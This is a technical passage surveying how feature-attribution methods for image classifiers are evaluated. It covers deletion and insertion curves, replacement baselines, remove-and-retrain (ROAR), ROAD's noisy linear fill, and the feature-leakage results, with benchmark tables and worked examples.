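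In the running example at (2, 1, 0), gradient times input is zero for every feature and FullGrad spreads the bias of 1 evenly, so the local scores are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With the same settings, the averaging formula gives about (0.29, 0.23, 0.17). DGA ranks the features correctly, which FullGrad could not, because dimming the input produces a distilled input, (0.5, 0.25, 0), below the kink, where x1 and x2 have nonzero slopes. But x3 gets almost a quarter of the total attribution, all of it from the evenly spread bias. Replacing uniform FullGrad with gradient times input would give (0.125, 0.0625, 0), which assigns nothing to x3 and has the same proportions as integrated gradients.

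### The experiments

Jeon and colleagues ran removal tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with three networks, using N = 30 and q = 0.9. They removed pixels either least relevant first (LeRF) or most relevant first (MoRF) and averaged the probability of the target class along the way, so a good map has a high LeRF score and a low MoRF score. The table shows ResNet-18:

| Method | LeRF (high is good) | MoRF (low is good) |
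|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.114 | 0.050 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.145 | 0.124 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.158 | 0.038 |
| Guided IG | 0.185 | 0.029 |
| FullGrad | 0.448 | 0.131 |
| DGA | 0.533 | 0.019 |
| DGA, weak mask only | 0.551 | 0.034 |
| DGA, extreme mask only | 0.479 | 0.014 |

DGA beat the other methods in both orders on all three networks. This is more impressive than leading in one order, because a method's rank can depend on the order. FullGrad, for example, was second under LeRF and last under MoRF. The last two rows show that each mask helps with a different test. The weak-contributor mask helps to find what the network can do without, and the extreme-positive-contributor mask helps to find what it needs.

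Some of DGA's gain comes simply from ignoring negative evidence. When the researchers discarded negative contributions at every point along the path of integrated gradients, its LeRF score rose from 0.158 to 0.339, nearly half of the distance to DGA's score, while its MoRF score hardly changed. The use of Uniform FullGrad as the local score matters less. With gradient times input instead, DGA still reached 0.506 under LeRF and 0.028 under MoRF.

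DGA's results are much weaker on the correlation test for sensitivity-n. Jeon and colleagues deleted 100 random sets of patches per image and compared the sum of the deleted patches' scores with the drop in ResNet-18's output. DGA had the highest correlation at all nine set sizes, but the values were only 0.08 to 0.10. Integrated gradients ranged from 0.01 to 0.07, and FullGrad was close to zero or below it. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in the drops, so even DGA's scores predict almost nothing about the effect of these deletions.

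In a retraining test on CIFAR-10, the researchers replaced the top-ranked pixels of each image with the image's average pixel value and trained a small convolutional network from scratch, repeating this ten times. Accuracy fell most steeply when DGA ranked the pixels, even when only 10% of them were removed.

### Built by erasing and tested by erasing

DGA computes its scores from the network's responses to partly erased images, and the removal tests also measure those responses. DGA may therefore do well because it is adapted to how the network behaves on such images, even if the network behaves differently on intact ones. The researchers also chose N and q by their LeRF and MoRF scores on 1,000 separate images, so they tuned the method to the same tests they used to evaluate it.

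The objection isn't enough to dismiss the results. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also uses darkened copies of a photograph to explain it, and it did far worse under LeRF. RISE, which also erases pixels, reached 0.410 under LeRF and a poor 0.115 under MoRF on ResNet-18, so erasing features doesn't guarantee good scores. The tests also vary in how closely they match the method. Sensitivity-n sets pixels to zero, exactly as DGA does, yet it gave the weakest result. The retraining test replaces pixels with average values and trains a new network. In their 2023 paper, which repeats most of the scores for the older methods, Jeon and colleagues describe filling deleted pixels with zeros in one order and starting from a blurred picture in the other. If they did the same in 2022, the objection applies fully to MoRF but only partly to LeRF.

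Independent tests would help settle this, but there seem to be none. Even the researchers themselves compared their next method, which averages integrated gradients over random paths, with FullGrad and Guided IG but not with DGA. It scored 0.515 and 0.018 on ResNet-18, about level with DGA. Across both orders and all three networks, it would have beaten DGA in four of the six comparisons and lost the other two.

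The 2023 paper also casts some doubt on the size of DGA's lead over Guided IG. It gives Guided IG a score of 0.020 for removing the highest-scoring pixels on ResNet-18, while the 2022 paper gives 0.029. The other Guided IG scores are identical, so one of these two figures is presumably a misprint. If the 2023 figure is correct, DGA's advantage in that test shrinks from 0.010 to 0.001.

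## Deleting and inserting features

Most of the evidence for the methods described so far comes from tests that delete or restore features in order of attribution. These tests require only a ranking of the features and a way to blank them out, so nobody has to mark the correct answers by hand. But the value used to replace deleted features can change which method scores best, and researchers have begun to train attribution methods on the test itself.

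### Two curves and their areas

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective alternative to judging heat maps by eye. A map that marks the whole of a handwritten 3, for example, looks sensible but doesn't show what distinguishes it from an 8. They extended an earlier test, pixel flipping, from binary inputs to colour photographs. The test replaces small regions of the picture, starting with the most relevant (MoRF), and records how far the class score f falls. *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) gives the formula for the area over the resulting curve:

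AOPC = average over images of (1/(L + 1)) · [sum of f(x(0)) − f(x(k)) for k = 0, ..., L]

Here x(k) is the image after k replacements. In the original version, each region is nine by nine pixels and the replacements are random colours. A good map gives a large area in MoRF order and a small one in LeRF order. Samek and colleagues compared methods on three collections of photographs and concluded that LRP explained classifiers better than the plain gradient and Deconvnet did.

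The deletion and insertion scores in earlier sections come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. They average the class probability itself instead of its fall, so a low deletion score is good. For an image with N pixels:

deletion = (1/N) · [sum of f(image without its top k pixels) for k = 1, ..., N]

insertion = (1/N) · [sum of f(image with only its top k pixels) for k = 1, ..., N]

Petsiuk and colleagues blank out pixels differently in the insertion and deletion tests. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the photograph, because restoring an oval patch to a plain canvas might lead the network to classify it as a balloon. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but Petsiuk and colleagues made them partly for their effect on the scores, and the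 blurred canvas raised every method's insertion score.

They prefer these tests to hand-drawn boxes, which would penalise a map for correctly showing that a classifier recognises cars by the road. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares attribution methods for a vision transformer on 565 photographs and shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. The methods include RG, a variant of LRP with adjustable settings, and AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers.

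| Method | Share of attribution on the object (high is good) | Pixel-flipping area, first 20% of flips (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| RG, default settings | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| RG, tuned to mark the object | 0.711 | 7.48 |

SmoothGrad improves on the plain gradient in both columns. Tuning RG concentrates its map on the object but worsens its pixel-flipping result. A map can therefore become tidier and more plausible while its ranking predicts the network's responses less well.

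### What a ranking leaves out

In the running example at (2, 1, 0), deleting x1 alone or x2 alone does not change the output, but deleting both removes all of it. The table gives the scores for three rankings when 0 replaces a deleted feature. Swapping x1 and x2 would not change any entry.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score | Insertion minus deletion |
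|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

Integrated gradients ranks x3 last and scores best, while IDGI ranks it first and scores worst. Insertion alone doesn't show that x2 should come before x3, because x1 already saturates the model. Deletion alone doesn't show whether x1 or x3 should come first. The difference between the two scores distinguishes all three rankings.

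However, no ranking can show that x1 and x2 are substitutes. The function min(x1, x2) also outputs 1 at (2, 1, 0), but it needs both features, so deleting either one removes the whole output. The ranking x1, x2, x3 gets the best possible scores for both functions, so someone who sees only the ranking can't tell whether x2 can replace x1 or is needed alongside it.

Sometimes no single ranking is right for every number of deletions. Suppose the running example had a fourth feature, x4, that added 0.3 to the output. The most damaging single deletion would be x4, since deleting x1 or x2 alone has no effect. The most damaging pair would be x1 and x2, which does not include x4. For tests that keep features instead of deleting them, Møller and colleagues state that one ranking is best at every size if the best set of n features is always contained in the best set of n + 1. They concede that this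 condition is arguably unrealistic for many real models.

### From a steep curve to a faithful map

To treat a steep deletion curve as a sign of faithfulness, one has to accept three premises:

1. The network's outputs on altered images are informative about how it handled the original.
2. The output drops when, and because, the deletion removes information that the network was using.
3. An attribution claims only that some features matter more than others, so its ranking is the right thing to test.

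Testing with altered images is questionable because the images can be out of distribution. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response may depend on accidents of training that don't affect ordinary predictions. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared methods including random masking and concluded that pixel flipping mixes the effects of lost information and isolated pixels. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that integrated gradients lowered the output fastest at first but then stalled, and it shows an altered image whose content clearly disagrees with the network's prediction. Deleting those scattered pixels seems to have worked partly like an adversarial attack, in which case a map can do well early in the test because it is grainy.

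When features are redundant, deleting one can remove information without lowering the output, as with x1 and x2. Photographs contain many such substitutes, such as a dog's left and right ears, which support the same conclusion. The test partly compensates by deleting features cumulatively, so the output eventually drops. But the drop appears only when the last substitute is removed, so the curve doesn't show how much the earlier deletions contributed. A drop also doesn't always reflect lost information, since a black patch may lower the score by adding evidence for another class.

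The test depends only on how the scores rank the features, not on their magnitudes. In the running example, the scores (2/3, 1/3, 0), (0.34, 0.33, 0.32) and (100, 1, 0) all give the same curves. A method could overstate one feature's contribution a hundredfold without changing its test result. This is harmless if the user only wants to know where to look first, but it matters for properties such as completeness, which depend on the magnitudes.

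### How the replacement value decides the winner

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the ranking of attribution methods depends on what replaces the removed pixels. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods applied to a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The 11 replacements included random noise, single colours such as black or the dataset's average, shuffled pixels from the same image, and scrambled spatial frequencies. Deletion rankings changed so much with the replacement that a researcher could choose a replacement to favour a particular method, and the same happened with a vision transformer. Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet50 and slightly unstable on the transformer.

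Picard and colleagues show that the problem arises even for a linear model, f(x) = w1·x1 + ... + wn·xn + b. Replacing feature i with 0 lowers the output by w_i·x_i at that step and every later one. The deletion score is therefore lowest when features are removed in decreasing order of w_i·x_i. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, one-at-a-time deletion and RISE all produce this order.

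Their other proposition concerns a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted feature. On average, the noise changes the output by half the feature's weight, w_i/2, so the best order depends only on the weights and not on the input. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal. This conclusion has the sign wrong, because the noise is positive on average and so raises the output when the weight is positive. Starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest deletion score, which reverses the gradient's order. The proposition would be correct for noise between −1 and 0.

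Different replacements still give conflicting rankings after this correction. In the investor example, setting the investments to zero makes x1 more important, while subtracting a random amount of up to a dollar from each makes x2 more important. These are the two correct rankings from the first section, and the tests disagree because the first measures contribution and the second measures sensitivity.

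That defence doesn't cover the experiments, where noise replaced the pixels rather than being added to them. In a linear model, replacing a feature with noise between 0 and 1 lowers the output by w_i·(x_i − 1/2) on average, which is the integrated gradients score for a mid-grey baseline. More generally, the method that does best on the test for a linear model is the one whose baseline equals the test's replacement value. A lender may have a reason to compare an applicant with a particular reference applicant, but someone asking why a network recognised a dog rarely cares whether the baseline is black or grey.

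### Why insertion looks stable

To find out why insertion rankings varied less, Picard and colleagues measured how far out of distribution each altered image was, using the distance from its internal features in the network to those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out of distribution, compared with about 20% of the deletion score. Insertion starts from an image with no content, so it favours whichever method brings the network back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps. Picard and colleagues argue that this hides the influence of the replacement, and that the stable rankings therefore do not show that insertion is reliable.

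The finding for deletion follows partly from how the score is calculated. The score adds up the network's outputs, which are highest in the early steps, before the image has changed much. Two methods may still differ mainly in the later steps, where the images look less natural. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) nevertheless prefers deletion because it tests the network close to the original image. It also observes that diffuse maps tend to do better on insertion and sharp maps on deletion, so smoothing a map could improve its insertion score and worsen its deletion score.

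Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without producing unfamiliar images. No existing replacement did both, and those that removed more information also moved the images further out of distribution. A ResNet50 even confidently classified images made entirely of the usual replacements. Filling the gaps with a generative model doesn't solve this. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a good map marks the snow, and the generative model replaces the deleted snow with more snow.

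They propose a replacement specific to each network: an image for which the network's penultimate layer outputs zeros, so that only the constants of the last layer determine the logits. They keep the strengths r of the image's spatial frequencies fixed at natural values and search for the phases φ that come closest to this:

φ* = the phases φ that minimise ‖h(F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ)))‖²

Here F⁻¹ turns frequencies into an image, and h is the network up to the penultimate layer. The resulting image removed more information than the usual replacements at a given distance from the training data. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. A patch of this image pasted into a photograph also has edges and surroundings, so the network may get more information from the patch than from the whole image. A better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the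 training data doesn't establish that the new ranking of attribution methods is correct.

### Combining the curves or adapting the network

In a 2024 paper, Blücher and colleagues proposed combining the two removal orders to reduce the dependence on the replacement. Their symmetric relevance gain is the area under the curve for removing the least important features first, minus the area for removing the most important first. Removing the least important features first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, so the measure equals insertion minus deletion when both use the same replacement. According to Picard and colleagues, the measure gave consistent rankings in the original experiments, but the rankings were unstable again when they repeated the comparison with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements. They attribute the difference to the original choice of replacements,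 which removed little information. The running example gives another reason to combine the scores, because their difference identified errors that each score missed. However, the difference can't correct a fault that affects both curves.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) changes the network instead, by fine-tuning it to reduce the out-of-distribution problem before the test. It reports better assessments of explanations than earlier measures gave on several kinds of data. But fine-tuning may change which features a network relies on, so a result for the tuned network need not hold for the original. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this mismatch by making the tuned model the one that people use. It fine-tunes RoBERTa, a language model, on texts with some words masked, and performance didn't fall on any of 16 datasets. A statistical test confirmed that masked texts were no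 longer out of distribution. This works for someone who is about to deploy a model, not for someone explaining a decision that another model has already made. (Retraining a network from scratch on the altered images is a more drastic remedy.)

### Training on the test

If the area under these curves measures faithfulness, one can train a network to produce maps that score well, without using the theory of gradients. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) made the insertion and deletion scores differentiable so that they could be used in training. Two methods from 2026 train a separate network to produce the maps and leave the classifier unchanged.

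Ra-NEM, the method of Møller and colleagues, reads the classifier's internal features and outputs a score for each pixel. In each training step, it keeps a random number of top-scoring pixels and fills the rest with black, blur or noise. It then adjusts the scores to raise the classifier's probability for the original class. Selecting the top pixels has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses a smooth approximation. Møller and colleagues trained it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows insertion minus deletion, where higher is better:

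| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |

Ra-NEM came first on three networks but fifth of nine on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suspect that it sometimes marks the wrong area because it predicts a map without testing it on the image. It takes about 0.004 seconds per map, compared with 13 seconds for RISE. Its lead over filtered gradients is smaller than their comparison suggests. They compare Ra-NEM's score of 0.607 on ResNet50 with 0.407 for integrated gradients with FORGrad, which appears to be an average over all four networks. Ra-NEM's average over the four is 0.494.

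Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train on both scores at once. Their method, AHA, compares each region's attribution a_i with evenly spaced target values p_j, one for each rank:

L_ij = −(a_i − p_j)²

Repeated rescaling of the rows and columns turns these similarities into a soft ranking, in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. Small changes in the map then produce small changes in the deletion and insertion scores, so ordinary gradient training can improve those scores. On a vision transformer and 50,000 ImageNet photographs, AHA scored 0.473 for insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.496 for TIS, which removes sets of patches from the transformer's input, and 0.369 for integrated gradients. The user can also run a few more training steps on each image at test time, and three such steps raised AHA's score to 0.527.

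### Does a trained score still measure faithfulness?

Møller and colleagues defend their training target by arguing that researchers widely consider these curves important measures of whether an attribution captures how the model works. They add that they vary both the fill and the number of pixels during training. The score summarizes how a classifier responds to altered images regardless of how the map was produced, but once it is the training target, it is weaker evidence of anything beyond those responses. If a method designed without the test does well, faithfulness is a natural explanation, but a map trained to raise the score may instead exploit quirks in how the classifier handles masked images. Schinagl and colleagues train on regions instead of single pixels because pixel-level training could find patterns that target the classifier's weaknesses.

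The maps themselves can be ambiguous in this way. In one example, Ra-NEM marks the shaft of a hammer but only the outline of its head, and Møller and colleagues infer that the classifier doesn't need most of the head. But an outline on a blank background also looks like a drawing of a hammer, so the classifier may be responding to a shape that the mask created, like the balloon that worried Petsiuk and colleagues.

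Changing the test helps to distinguish these possibilities. Møller and colleagues trained one version of Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with noise as the only fill, then tested it with blur for insertion and black for deletion. It scored 0.465, almost the same as the version trained on all three fills (0.468), so the result doesn't depend on training with the test's replacement values. Ra-NEM is trained to find pixels that are sufficient for the prediction, but its top pixels also seem to be necessary. Blacking out the top pixels first changed ResNet50's prediction after 17% of the image on average, compared with 24% for RISE and 31% for integrated gradients.

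AHA's advantage shrinks on measures that differ from its target. Schinagl and colleagues evaluated it on 5,000 photographs with two further tests: MAS, which takes the size of the scores into account, and ROAD, which fills deleted regions with a noisy blend of their surroundings. They included MDA, which also optimises the deletion and insertion scores but does so separately for each image. Higher is better in every column:

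| Method | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |

AHA still beats TIS on ROAD, but only by 0.012. MDA beats TIS on the scores it optimises but does worse than TIS on ROAD. Some of the gain from optimisation therefore seems specific to how the original test blanks out pixels, though both trained methods do far better than TIS on MAS.

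A transfer experiment also shows that maps can score well without using any information about the model they are supposed to explain. Schinagl and colleagues took the map-making network they had trained for one vision transformer and used it to explain another. It scored 0.650, only 9% below the 0.715 of the network trained for the second transformer, and above the 0.624 of MDA, which had optimised its maps for that transformer. The researchers present this as an advantage, since it saves retraining. The two transformers may rely on the same parts of these pictures, which both classify correctly. If so, a high score on these pictures can't show that a map would reveal mistakes specific to one model.

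Schinagl and colleagues also built a model with a known peculiarity by adding a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and fine-tuning a transformer on the altered data. The fine-tuned transformer correctly classified every test photograph of sunglasses with a circle. The AHA network trained on the original transformer highlighted ordinary features of the class but did not highlight the circle. Its map shifted to the circle over five extra training steps that used the fine-tuned transformer's responses to deletion and insertion.

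## Removing features and retraining

When deleting pixels lowers a network's output, the cause may be lost information or merely an unfamiliar image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, try to separate the two by training a new network on images that already have pixels missing. The new network can learn to ignore the blanks, so if its accuracy is still low, the missing pixels presumably held information that the rest of the picture lacks. They call the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

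1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from random starting weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means a better map.

Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on three photograph datasets: ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. They compared 18 ways of ranking pixels and also ran a companion test that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Two of the rankings, a random order and an edge detector, are controls that ignore the network.

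The procedure was first checked on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The features were removed in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until the informative features began to be removed.

### How much accuracy survives

Removing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network, not from lost information.

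The table shows accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. SmoothGrad and the two methods below it all use the plain gradient.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% |
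| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal, and SmoothGrad did even worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, with 66.8% for the plain gradient, 11.1% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.4% for VarGrad. The basic methods did worse than random removal at nearly every level, although guided backpropagation was slightly ahead when only 10% of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran the test on CIFAR-10 and also found that integrated gradients did poorly, despite the axioms it satisfies. It left out ImageNet because the test would have required training too many networks.

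### Why squaring made such a difference

The order of removal partly explains this result. Hooker and colleagues ranked signed scores from the most positive to the most negative. If three pixels score 3, 0 and −3, the test removes the pixel scoring −3 last, even though the network responds to it as strongly as to the pixel scoring 3. After 90% of the pixels are removed, only the most negative tenth remain. On Birdsnap, a network trained on that tenth of SmoothGrad's ranking reached 65.0% accuracy, and one trained on the most positive tenth reached 64.6%. Both were close to the accuracy of a network trained on whole images.

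Squaring the scores puts the 3 and the −3 together at the top of the ranking. But squaring a single map, without noisy copies, made the basic methods only slightly better than random. Most of the gain appears when the scores from the noisy copies are squared before they are averaged, so that slopes of opposite sign don't cancel. VarGrad differs only in subtracting the square of the average slope, and it gives similar maps because that average was small in many of the images.

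That doesn't explain why steep slopes should mark the most informative pixels, since in the running example they mark the useless x3. Hooker and colleagues noticed that on photographs the two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels scattered across the image. They left the explanation to later work.

The shape of the removed area may account for much of the difference, because a network can often guess a single missing pixel from its neighbours but can't guess a whole missing bird that way. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured the effect of shape alone on CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs. A retrained network reached 62.0% accuracy after they removed 90% of the pixels at random, but only 5.3% after they removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. The rectangle would therefore look like an excellent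 attribution, even though it was chosen without any information about a network.

Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps slightly before running ROAR. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. They argue that the improvement can't come from added information about the network, because a blur without access to the network can only preserve or destroy such information, a principle known as the data processing inequality.

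The proof uses two features, x1 and x2. The label always equals x1, and x2 is irrelevant. One attribution map gives the top rank to whichever feature a given model treats as important. A second map always ranks x1 first, so it contains no information about the model. But removing its top feature always removes the information needed to predict the label, so it gets a better ROAR result than the first map.

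The blurring result is weaker evidence of a bias towards solid shapes than it looks, because blurring could improve the ranking itself. In the same way, the average of ten noisy measurements contains no more information than the ten measurements do, but it is usually a better estimate than any one of them. The random rectangle is stronger evidence, because there was no ranking to improve. Song and colleagues also found that the raggedness of the removed areas, measured by how often neighbouring pixels differ, accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. They recommend reporting this measure next to the ROAR result.

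### The new network and the old one

ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A perfect map attributes the output entirely to that feature. When ROAR removes that feature and retrains, the new network learns to use the second, so accuracy doesn't change and the map appears to have failed.

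Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy is gone, which is why they test several levels of removal. A sharp fall would show that the features were redundant, but not which copy the original network used. They also argue that when accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This depends on the original and retrained networks learning similar features. Some evidence suggests that networks of the same design do so, but the random rectangle shows that accuracy can collapse without any map of what the original network used. ROAR directly measures how much information about the label disappears with the pixels.

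### When the holes give away the answer

Removing pixels can also add information. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a map correctly marks the object. Removing those pixels leaves a grey hole on the same side. The new network can learn the side from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the correct map scores badly.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that real maps leak a lot of class information in this way. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which are black-and-white images showing the pixels a method would remove. With masks from integrated gradients averaged by SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images.

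They separate the leak from the rest with an identity about mutual information, I, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(x'; C) = I(x'; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x')

Here x' is the altered image, C is the class and M is the mask. The left side limits the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels when the mask is already known, which is what the test should measure. The next term is the information in the mask alone. The last term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is the information the mask would still add when the altered image is already known.

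In the left-or-right task, suppose that the two sides are equally common and that the remaining background reveals nothing:

| Fill | Pixels, given the mask | Mask alone | Mitigator | Total | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Undetectable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

When the fill reveals which pixels were replaced, the mitigator is zero and the whole leak remains. The mitigator cancels the leak if the replaced pixels can't be identified.

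### ROAD

Rong and colleagues therefore look for a fill that is hard to detect. Their method, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. This patch of brightness values has two missing pixels, p and q:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | p | q | 0.3 |
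| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each missing pixel is a neighbour of the other, so we have to solve two equations together:

p = (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + q)/6 + (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3)/12 = 0.45 + q/6

q = (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + p)/6 + (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3)/12 = 0.30 + p/6

The solution is p ≈ 0.51 and q ≈ 0.39, so the filled pixels darken gradually from the brighter side to the darker one. Adding a little random noise then keeps a network from recognising these pixels by their exact fit. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained to spot replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with a constant colour, and many more when they were filled this way.

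The new fill also changed how well different versions of the test agree. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and compared the rankings by rank correlation:

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
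| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", skips retraining, which no longer made much difference to the rankings. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

The fill also changed the ranking of SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients. With a constant colour and retraining, it was the worst of four related methods under MoRF and the best under LeRF. With the noisy linear fill, it was the best under both, ahead of the squared version and VarGrad. SmoothGrad's poor results in ROAR may thus be partly due to leakage, at least on CIFAR-10. For guided backpropagation, however, the squared version was still among the best.

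The agreement between removal orders didn't extend to larger photographs. On Food-101, without retraining, the correlation between MoRF and LeRF fell from 0.32 when removed pixels were filled with a constant colour to −0.03 with the new fill. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves were very close there, so small differences could reorder them. They also think perfect agreement may be undesirable, because a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

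ROAD doesn't remove the preference for solid shapes either. It fills removed pixels from their neighbours, which restores much of the information the test was supposed to delete when the pixels are scattered, but not when they form a large hole. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Researchers still use ROAD, sometimes to distinguish between very similar methods. In their 2026 comparison of path methods on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that Spectral IG did best under LeRF on all three networks. Under MoRF, a competitor beat it on two of them by about 0.001 to 0.003, a difference that variation between random seeds could explain.

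Other tests still train the network but limit what it can learn from the masks. *F-Fidelity* fine-tunes on random masks, which don't depend on the attributions being tested. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) includes a version that ranks pixels by the size of their scores and fine-tunes only the network's final classifying layer. According to *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, a version of ROAR for text also leaks the correct label.

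### Comparing the top with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, use retraining to test whether pixels with steeper slopes really matter more. They train one network on images that show only the top k% of pixels, ranked by the absolute gradient, and another on images that show only the bottom k%:

DiffROAR = accuracy with only the top k% − accuracy with only the bottom k%

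A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the low-ranked pixels were more useful. Replacing hidden pixels with random noise instead of zeros didn't change the results on CIFAR-10.

For small fully connected networks, the gradient's score was positive on photographs of house numbers but no better than random on pictures of clothing. For residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below about 40%. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training raised them further. With 20% of pixels visible, three other network designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training. The gradients of adversarially trained networks produce differently shaped masks, so the shape bias could explain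 part of this gap.

### Feature leakage

To check the result without retraining, Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image consists of a signal block and a null block, stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square pattern in every image.

Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking the null block almost never changed a prediction. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit on top in every image, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. They call the effect feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the deciding feature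 appears in other images.

The gradient may be right about the network, because the output might well change if someone began to draw a digit in the null block. But integrated gradients, LRP and deleting patches one at a time, which are meant to measure contributions instead of sensitivity, also marked the null block in ordinary networks. So did guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad at three noise levels. In some images, LRP marked only the null block.

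Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. Each input has d blocks. One of the first d/2, chosen at random, contains a signal whose sign gives the class, and all the blocks contain faint noise. They show that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, some classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes has equally large gradients on all of the first d/2 blocks and zero gradients on the rest. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it reaches a classifier with the largest margin. They don't prove that every such classifier leaks, but networks with 10,000 hidden units leaked in their experiment.

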